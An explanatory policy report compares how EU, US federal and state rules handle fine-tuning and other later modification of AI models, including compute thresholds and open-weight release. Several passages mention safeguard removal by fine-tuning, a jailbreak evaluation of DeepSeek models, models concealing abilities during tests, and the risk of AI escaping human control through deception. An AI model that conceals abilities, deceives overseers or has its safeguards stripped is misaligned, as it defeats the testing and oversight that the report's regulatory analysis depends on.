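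Since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, its publicly known steps have concerned companies as developers of models, not as modifiers of other companies' models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models to report problems, alongside tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

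Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute. The one-third rule has the same weakness, because it compares the modifier's own compute figure with one that usually comes from the original developer.

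## Do the EU's systemic-risk rules look at later modification?

The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk cover later modification more fully than its rules for ordinary general-purpose models. The compute threshold that puts most models in this class does not reflect abilities that outsiders could add. For a model below the threshold, the Commission may consider how readily it learns when deciding whether to designate it. Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess the risks of foreseeable changes, and cheap fine-tuning matters most at this stage.

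### What the compute threshold counts

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models and so belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise.

The threshold applies to a model's "cumulative" compute. According to recital 111, this covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital doesn't specify whether training after deployment counts, or whether some fine-tuning runs are too small to count. Under the guidelines, the provider must keep a running total throughout the model's life, so its own training after deployment does count. The guidelines refer to the provider's own use of compute, so an outsider's fine-tuning presumably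 adds nothing to that total.

A provider that contests its model's classification under Article 52 bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a powerful model harmless. A provider therefore can't remove its model from the systemic-risk category by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This is sensible because outsiders can cheaply remove refusals from an open-weight model.

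The European Commission lets a provider contest classification if its model would pose no systemic risk even without safety measures. This rule is harder to apply when training data has been filtered. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was arguably a safety measure but also made the model worse at hacking. Moonshot could compare the model with an unfiltered version it had trained, but most developers would not have one.

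### Teachers and students

For the top class, the guidelines count more than the compute used to update a model's own parameters. A developer that trains on private synthetic data must include the compute used to generate it, including any data it discarded. A developer that starts from existing parameters must also include the compute used to train them. Developers can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a parent model used in distillation.

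Suppose a company has a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. The company trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the teacher generated. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

| Computation | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher: 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) | 3 × 10^26 | No |
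| Generating 1 trillion tokens: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, if the data is private |
| Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × (9 × 10^12) | 5.4 × 10^24 | Yes |

The student's total is 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although its teacher's total is 30 times the threshold. If the company had generated ten answers for each one it kept, generation would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student in the top class. Publishing all the generated data would remove the student from that class, because the Commission doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes it because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public material.

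The guidelines give no reason for excluding the teacher's training. Including it would put almost every small model distilled from a leading one in the top class, however limited the small model was.

### Four ways around a threshold

Before the guidelines came out, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analysed four possible loopholes, including distillation.

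| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 14.4% more compute gives a detectable general improvement | The provider's own fine-tuning counts |
| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Generating private data counts, but training the teacher does not |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20–76% less compute | Both rounds of training count, with no adjustment for the saving |
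| Using more computation for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Not mentioned |

To get the figure for fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest reliable improvement in a model's general ability. They put this at a 2 per cent fall in its prediction error on test data. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, compute must grow by a factor of

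0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning above that level, and thought the EU probably counted fine-tuning already. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from the small adjustments that thousands of people make to open-weight models. The test would do this reasonably well for general ability but would miss large gains in one field, such as the improvement in mathematics that Muennighoff and colleagues achieved.

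The evidence for a tenfold reduction in compute from reusing a teacher model is weaker. Some of it comes from student models a tenth the size of their teachers, and a smaller model is not necessarily as capable. Other estimates come from agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the paper's plotted comparison of language models, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

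Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators either treat a student model as above the threshold whenever its teacher is, or lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for student models. The Commission adopted neither proposal. The second would cover the student in the example above, but also students that had learned little.

A company might also keep a powerful teacher model unreleased and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos note that whether this worked would depend on whether regulators checked unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. A teacher that generates a product's training data might count as essential to that product, and therefore as on the market, but the guidelines do not address this case.

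The fourth technique involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A user with enough computing power might have the model attempt a problem hundreds of times and pick the best answer. The resulting ability is a displayed one, though each use takes a lot of computation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training compute. They admit that enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where the technique could replace the most training compute and hundreds of smaller models might need monitoring.

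### Designation and the ability to learn

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account, including the model's size, data, compute and number of users. The list also covers benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training and how adaptable it is in learning new, distinct tasks.

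The number of tasks measures displayed ability, while adaptability is closer to reachable ability. The definition of a general-purpose model does not refer to reachable ability as directly. However, the annex does not specify a training budget or the kind of learning it means. The Commission could limit adaptability to learning from examples in a prompt. A wider reading seems better, because the annex lists adaptability beside tasks done "without additional training", which suggests that adaptability may include what training would add.

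Adaptability is one of many considerations. The same item also covers autonomy and access to tools, and the European Commission says in its published answers that such factors can be decisive.

The main limitation is that Article 51 applies only to models that already count as general-purpose under Article 3(63). The Commission could rely on adaptability to move a chatbot from the ordinary class to the systemic-risk class, but it could not use Annex XIII to bring in the manual translator, BERT or the genome model. Adaptability therefore has no role in classifying these specialist models, where it would make the most difference.

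Designation could still be useful for an open-weight general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP that proved easy to make dangerous. The Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If it succeeded, the original provider would take on the extra duties as soon as it learned of the decision, and could not ask for a reassessment for at least six months.

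More detailed criteria may take a while. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal document had given them a lower priority. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), it was uncertain whether this ruled out adopting them that year. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on several benchmarks and comparing the result with that of a reference model chosen by the authority. Its suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. These would mainly show what a model can already do, so the Commission would need another way to measure adaptability.

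### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, which include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and security. This gives the Commission a basis for asking about later modification. The voluntary Code of Practice covers this assessment in its Safety and Security chapter.

Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the chance of a test underestimating the model, or of the model concealing an ability. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computation per answer. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Testers must also match how they expect other companies to use the model, including any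 tools it would have.

This amounts to a test of reachable ability with a budget that depends on the likely attacker. If the scenario involves an amateur, removing the model's refusals and trying some well-known prompts might be enough. For a well-funded criminal group, the testers might need specialist data and a long training run, as in Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-120b. But the Code does not specify a budget or require fine-tuning in every evaluation, so two providers could follow it in good faith and do very different amounts of work.

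Other parts of the chapter are also relevant to modification. Signatories must consider how they will release the model, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and whether it can learn new tasks. Given their release plans, their safety measures must be robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, giving access to vetted users first and initially withholding the weights. When signatories judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for possible gains in capability after the assessment.

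The chapter does not prohibit open-weight releases. It requires signatories to protect a model's weights against theft, but only until they publish the weights. For an open-weight model, a thorough risk assessment before release matters more than protection against theft.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer had signed either, so several of the leading suppliers of open-weight models had not committed to the Code's methods.

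Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made during a model's life. Only harmonised technical standards can create a legal presumption of compliance, so following the Code does not create one (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

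### Which changes must the original provider foresee?

In the Commission's view, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the one-third limit will change the systemic risk. This doesn't mean that the provider can foresee the effects of every modification below the limit, and the guidelines do not state that it can. Someone might use secret data or an unknown technique to make a small modification with surprising results.

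Still, the original provider must consider small modifications, because it has to assess reasonably foreseeable effects. A modifier that is not a provider has no duty under this part of the Act to assess systemic risk. If the original provider didn't have to consider cheap fine-tuning either, the main risk assessment for an open-weight model would leave out one of the most likely ways to misuse it.

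Whether a provider can foresee a modification depends more on how familiar the method is than on how much compute it takes. Removing refusals is easy to predict. So is training on published scientific papers or hacking exercises, which a provider can try before release. A provider could hardly predict a fine-tuning method invented two years later. But its duty to assess risk lasts for the model's life, so it would have to reconsider the risk when it learned of the method.

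Large modifications just below the limit are harder to deal with. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a processor sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, reaching the limit would cost about $69 million. A provider that spent $10 million on test fine-tuning would use only 5 per cent of the original compute. An outsider that spent $50 million could fine-tune the model well beyond anything the provider had tested and still stay below the limit. Treating the outsider as the new provider might then be fairer, and the Commission's broader test of significant change would allow it.

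The European Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws, including those on liability. Someone who makes a model dangerous might therefore be liable for the harm it causes even if the Act does not treat them as a provider.

### Once the weights are public

Once the weights are public, the provider can no longer screen fine-tuning requests or close accounts. It can still stop distributing the model, ask hosting sites to remove dangerous versions, warn the companies that use it and publish a safer replacement, but none of this changes copies people have already downloaded.

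The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market, but a recall won't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The duty to report serious incidents is also harder to fulfil, because the provider can't see what people do with those copies.

A provider of an open-weight model therefore has to deal with most of the risk from fine-tuning before release. If its tests show that an attacker could cheaply add a dangerous ability, it can filter the training data and retrain the model, release a weaker model, or keep the weights private. Filtering seems more promising for specialist knowledge, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, than for hacking.

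This places a heavier burden on open-weight releases than on closed ones, even when the models perform equally well. The Act's recitals recognise that open-source models can contribute to research and innovation, and a strict view of what providers must foresee could discourage some useful releases. The extra testing is still easier to justify for systemic-risk models than for ordinary ones, because they could do more harm and their providers generally have more money.

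### The review of the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the act. About 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models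 were likely to cross the threshold within months. The July amendments to the Act did not change the systemic-risk class.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would reduce scrutiny of later modification. Models between the two figures could leave the systemic-risk class, and their providers would then no longer have to examine what an attacker might achieve by fine-tuning. The limit for modifiers that don't know how much compute went into a model with systemic risk is a third of the threshold, so it would also rise tenfold.

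The argument for a higher threshold is that the class is meant to cover the most advanced models, and many models just above 10^25 FLOP are no longer among them. But an older model does not become safer when newer ones overtake it. If its weights are public, better fine-tuning methods may make it more dangerous than it was at release.

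## How has US federal policy treated modifiable and open-weight models?

In October 2023, President Joe Biden created a category for AI models that were both broad and dangerous. He did so in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Unlike the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, the category expressly counted some abilities that a model did not yet have. An executive order directs federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

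### The dual-use foundation model

The order called the category "dual-use foundation models". A model had to have five features to belong to it.

| Feature | Do abilities gained through modification count? |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | No |
| Generally uses self-supervision | No |
| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | No |
| Is applicable across a wide range of contexts | Not expressly |
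| Performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | Yes, if the model "could be easily modified" to do so |

The order gave three examples of dangerous performance: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception.

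The wording about modification applied only to dangerous performance. A specialist model did not become a dual-use foundation model because it could easily learn 50 harmless tasks. The ability to learn a dangerous task counted only if the model was already large and broadly applicable.

The manual translator, with 2 billion parameters, would have been too small. A version with 30 billion parameters would have been large enough, but a model that only translates manuals is probably not "applicable" across a wide range of contexts. "Applicable" is looser than the EU's "competently performing", and arguably covers any use people can adapt a model for. But the drafters mentioned modification when they described danger and not when they described breadth, which suggests that they meant a model to be broadly applicable before anyone modified it.

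The order's definition went further than the EU's when a model was already broad. Suppose a large chatbot knew a lot of biology but was poor at planning laboratory work, and a short round of further training would fix this. The chatbot would have met the order's definition even before that training.

A model still met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using a dangerous ability. Regulators therefore needed the words about modification only for abilities that a model lacked or had in a weak form, because the definition already covered a model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests.

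### How easy is "easily"?

The order did not define "easily" in terms of money, time, data, computation or the skill of the person making the change. The 26-minute training run by Muennighoff and colleagues would surely count as easy if someone ran it on dangerous material. It is much less clear whether a modification would count if it required the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker.

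The order also doesn't specify who must find the modification easy. This matters because an expert might need months to give an open-weight model a dangerous ability, but could then post the new weights online for anyone to download. If the order was meant to keep non-experts from obtaining weapons, it would have made sense to base the test on what the most skilled likely modifier could do.

### The reporting thresholds

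The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The department was to define which models were covered. Until then, reporting was required for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

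This threshold left out many models that might have met the definition. If a model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, then

C = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is about 1/37 of the threshold. Such a model could have been large, broad and easy to make dangerous without its developer owing the government a report under the interim rule. In practice, training compute mattered far more than ease of modification.

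For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for the figure, but its drafters presumably thought a biology model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot.

The European Commission later chose the same number for its indicative criterion, with almost the opposite effect on biological models. The protein model ESM3 exceeds that number tenfold but does not meet the Commission's criterion. Under the US order, its developer would probably have had to report, because the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them. The genome model described earlier, at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of 22. A developer might have argued that the reporting duty applied to potential dual-use foundation models and that a model limited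 to biology was too narrow to qualify.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published reporting requirements for leading AI developers, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). They were still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

### What NTIA had to decide

The order also asked for a report on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone could download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, wrote the report. It received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

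NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of open weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or leave developers alone and perhaps encourage them. It based its answer on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what people can already do without them. It used this standard to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

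A risk had to pass three comparisons to count as marginal:

1. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It had to come from future open-weight models, over and above those already released. NTIA considered this comparison most relevant to proposals for restricting releases.

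Suppose someone is attempting a dangerous task, with these chances of success:

| What the person uses | Chance of success | Extra risk from the new open model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 5% | 7 points |
| A closed model whose developer blocks suspicious users | 7% | 5 points |
| The best open-weight model already released | 9% | 3 points |
| A new open-weight model, after fine-tuning | 12% | – |

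Blocking the new model's release would prevent at most the last 3 points, because the older open model is already available. The result also depends on the words "after fine-tuning", because testers who tried the new model only as released might find no extra risk if it refused to help or made too many mistakes. For a fair comparison, they would also have to fine-tune the older open model with the same budget, which might raise its figure above 9 per cent.

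### Fine-tuning in the NTIA report

NTIA treated customisation, including fine-tuning, as one of the main consequences of releasing weights, along with the developer's loss of control and people's ability to run the model on their own computers.

Among the risks, the agency noted that users could remove a model's safeguards and train it on specialist data, such as data on chemical or biological weapons. It thought fine-tuning would help hackers most if they worked regularly enough to have good training data and a place to experiment. Companies could also remove protections against discrimination before using a model to make decisions about people.

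NTIA pointed out that when customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface, the developer can screen the training data and mix in examples that promote safety. Neither safeguard works reliably once people have the weights. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore only the risk added by fine-tuning without the developer's oversight, rather than the total risk of fine-tuning.

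NTIA also counted fine-tuning among the main benefits of open models. Businesses can adapt a model to their products without sending private data to another company, and researchers can adapt one to an unusual dataset. The developer of an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health advice that the original developer might never have considered. NTIA's examples also included a model for detecting cyber threats and a language model adapted for Taiwan. Fine-tuning produces both the benefits and the risks at much the same cost, so a rule that made open models hard to fine-tune would reduce both.

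NTIA relied on public comments, two public events and existing research, and did not measure how much ability fine-tuning adds. It observed that customising a model takes far less money and skill than training one, and expected that difference to grow, but did not estimate what a given budget could achieve. In mid-2024, it judged that no existing model, open or closed, helped people make weapons of mass destruction more than information already on the internet did. That judgement is now more than two years old and did not cover everything people might train those models to do. The agency considered it unclear how the risk from improving open models compared with the risk from tricking closed ones, and called for more research.

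### Small models

NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the lower limit of the definition, and acknowledged that this excluded many capable models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small for the definition, even though it did better on several benchmarks than the older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough.

Biological models raised the same problem. According to NTIA, Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to fit most of the definition, but other biological design tools had only a few hundred million parameters. The agency wanted officials to discuss sufficiently capable tools of any size alongside dual-use foundation models.

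The best evidence of harm after fine-tuning came from models far too small to meet the legal definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model with 860 million parameters, could produce sexual images of children, and developers built fine-tuned versions of it into apps. NTIA explained that anyone with an open model needs only a set of images to fine-tune it for this purpose. Under the agency's second comparison, a risk that small models already create should not count as marginal. NTIA counted it anyway, concluding that open models had increased the risk beyond that from closed models and older technology. That conclusion about the harm seems right, but the agency did not apply its own test consistently.

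### The advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open model weights were appropriate or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for particular risks, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent abroad. It also noted that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights.

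An appendix gave an example of how monitoring might work. Officials would assess how much expertise someone needed to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate to an average adult's knowledge, and how hard the materials were to buy. If someone with a specialist master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either certain models or the materials. For some combinations of expertise and availability, the options also included controls on fine-tuning closed models through an interface.

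The example had no separate measure of how much fine-tuning the weapon-maker would need. An evaluator could count fine-tuning as part of the required expertise, but would still have to choose how much to try before scoring the model, because neither the example nor the order specified an amount.

NTIA also suggested ten factors for deciding which models to watch, because it expected any single number to go out of date. The factors included training data, versatility, the number of users and the ability to do tasks that nobody had trained the model for. They did not include the cost of adding a new ability.

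### Objections to marginal risk

Comparing each release with earlier ones can hide a gradual rise in risk. If every new open-weight model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely than the last, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10). A regulator could avoid this by also measuring risk against its level on a fixed date. NTIA recognised part of the problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. Its proposed thresholds for particular risks could also eventually catch a slow increase.

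Another objection is that comparing open models with closed ones sets too low a standard for developers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that ordinary use of open-weight models poses foreseeable risks, and that developers should have to reduce them to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. On this view, it doesn't matter that a closed model is equally risky. NTIA agreed that the government should manage the risks of both, so the disagreement is partly about which question to ask. The case for a law that applies to every model does not depend on marginal risk. But supporters of a law that restricts only open models have to show that openness increases risk, which requires some comparison with closed ones.

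NTIA admitted that its approach has a serious weakness, the most serious one here: researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive too late for the restriction to work. It proposed treating closed models as an early warning, since open models usually reach similar abilities later. This works reasonably well for abilities that models have at release, but less well for those gained through fine-tuning, because testing one company's closed model cannot show what outsiders will do with another company's open one. NTIA also recommended testing some models before developers publish their weights, which would help more, provided the testers fine-tuned them.

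### The policymaking runway

NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining the same one. This gap mattered because restrictions work best before any open model has the ability. In 2024 the agency expected open models to follow within "months or years".

The gap between open-weight and closed models is now at the short end of that range. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that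 open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking.

NTIA published its report nine months after Biden ordered it. If a government began a similar study when a closed model first showed a worrying ability, and open models caught up three months later, the study might finish six months after that. The government could gain some time by examining closed models before their release.

These estimates compare models as released, so open models may catch up sooner than estimated on some abilities. Someone who fine-tunes an open model for a particular task can close part of the gap without waiting for the next release, as Wallace and colleagues did in biology.

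The case for restricting American open models also depends on which country makes the best one. NTIA wrote in 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and it worried that rivals would build on them. It also warned that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept releasing comparable models. That warning applies more strongly now that the best open model is Chinese. Blocking the release of an American model six months behind the leaders would not keep its abilities from anyone who could download the Chinese one.

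### Promotion and export rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. This ended the order's definition and both of its reporting thresholds, and NTIA's report had only offered advice.

A few days earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had published an export rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, notes that other AI policies had also left out open-source AI. It argues that export controls on such models would be easy to get around and would disrupt innovation, and that the government should instead choose a suitable form of release for each model based on its risks. The exemption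 was practical, since a licence can't control a file that anyone may download, but it meant that the rule didn't cover the models that outsiders can most freely fine-tune. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came close to NTIA's third option, promoting openness. Under the plan, developers would choose between open and closed release, and agencies were to support open models, partly so that American ones would become standard around the world. NTIA was to help small businesses adopt open models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

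In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Because the testers got these answers through prompts alone, the results showed displayed ability and weak safeguards, but not what someone could have added by fine-tuning.

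### The covered frontier model

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which introduced the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3 of the order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to use it to set the threshold for the category (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with other trusted partners.

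Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully against two closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government could not have cut off access this way if the models' weights had already been public, because Anthropic could not have switched off copies held by others.

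In August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews. The framework exempts American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites people familiar with the plan as saying that it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

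The exemption is easier to defend on marginal risk than on the abilities a model could gain through fine-tuning. An American open model that is less capable than both the closed models and the best Chinese open model probably adds little risk as released. But reviewers who never see it cannot find out what it might do after fine-tuning. And if officials wait for a large gain in ability before reviewing open models, that gain may come in a model whose weights are already public, when a review could no longer prevent its spread.

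Supporters of open models fear that tighter rules would help China. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese progress, and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against testing, since a developer could have its model tested for a few weeks and still publish it.

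The administration has considered acting against foreign suppliers instead. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. China was apparently considering export limits on its own AI technology, including open-weight models. Lobbying continues in the United States, where the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

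### Which federal definition is in force?

The definition of "dual-use foundation model" has had no legal force since January 2025, and no public federal definition has replaced it. The US Code still contains the definition of artificial intelligence that Biden's order used, but that definition does not distinguish general models from specialist ones.

The federal government currently uses the category "covered frontier model", but outsiders cannot check which models belong to it. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, the White House had still not published the framework by 13 October 2026, and it remained unclear which models it covered. The public therefore does not know whether the testers fine-tune a model before scoring it, or with what budget.

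The published part of the test concerns hacking and does not require a model to perform many kinds of task, so a closed specialist model that was good enough at hacking might qualify. A biology model's biological abilities would not qualify it, however dangerous they were. The separate federal threshold that would have covered ESM3 no longer exists.

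## How do California and New York define the models they regulate?

No public federal definition is in force, so the binding American rules on powerful models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on these models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws now share a definition of a foundation model, which must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament proposed almost the same wording in 2023, but the final AI Act left it out.

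In California and New York, nearly all the duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that Biden's revoked executive order used the same threshold. Both states' definitions also seem to count what a model could learn, but the threshold means this wording has little practical effect.

Each state first passed a bill that did not mention adaptability, then enacted a different text.

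| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as signed (New York, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the model be adaptable? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum size | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
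| Whose fine-tuning compute counts? | The modifier's, from 3 × 10^25 operations if it costs over $10 million | The developer's, added to the original training | Not specified | As in SB 53 |
| Who is responsible for an outsider's cheap derivative? | The original developer, who must take reasonable care | No express rule | The original developer, if the harm was foreseeable and preventable | No express rule |
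| Could the law cover a narrow specialist? | Yes, if large enough | Very unlikely | Yes, if large enough | Very unlikely |

### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024. It covered any AI model above its size threshold, however narrow the model's abilities. A genome model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $400 million would have qualified even if it only predicted DNA.

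According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. The definition included capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. The final bill dropped the term. It required developers to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, but didn't specify how much fine-tuning they had to try.

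The final bill also divided responsibility between the original developer and anyone who changed the model. Someone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is close to the one set by the EU's one-third rule. For one trained with 10^27, the EU threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 until a state agency changed it.

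Below that level, the tuned model was supposed to be a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. But the wording seems to contain a drafting mistake. It describes a derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every fine-tune that costs $10 million or less. At the processor speed and price used in earlier examples, $10 million buys about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $62 million. Only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and about $62 million would count under this part of the definition.

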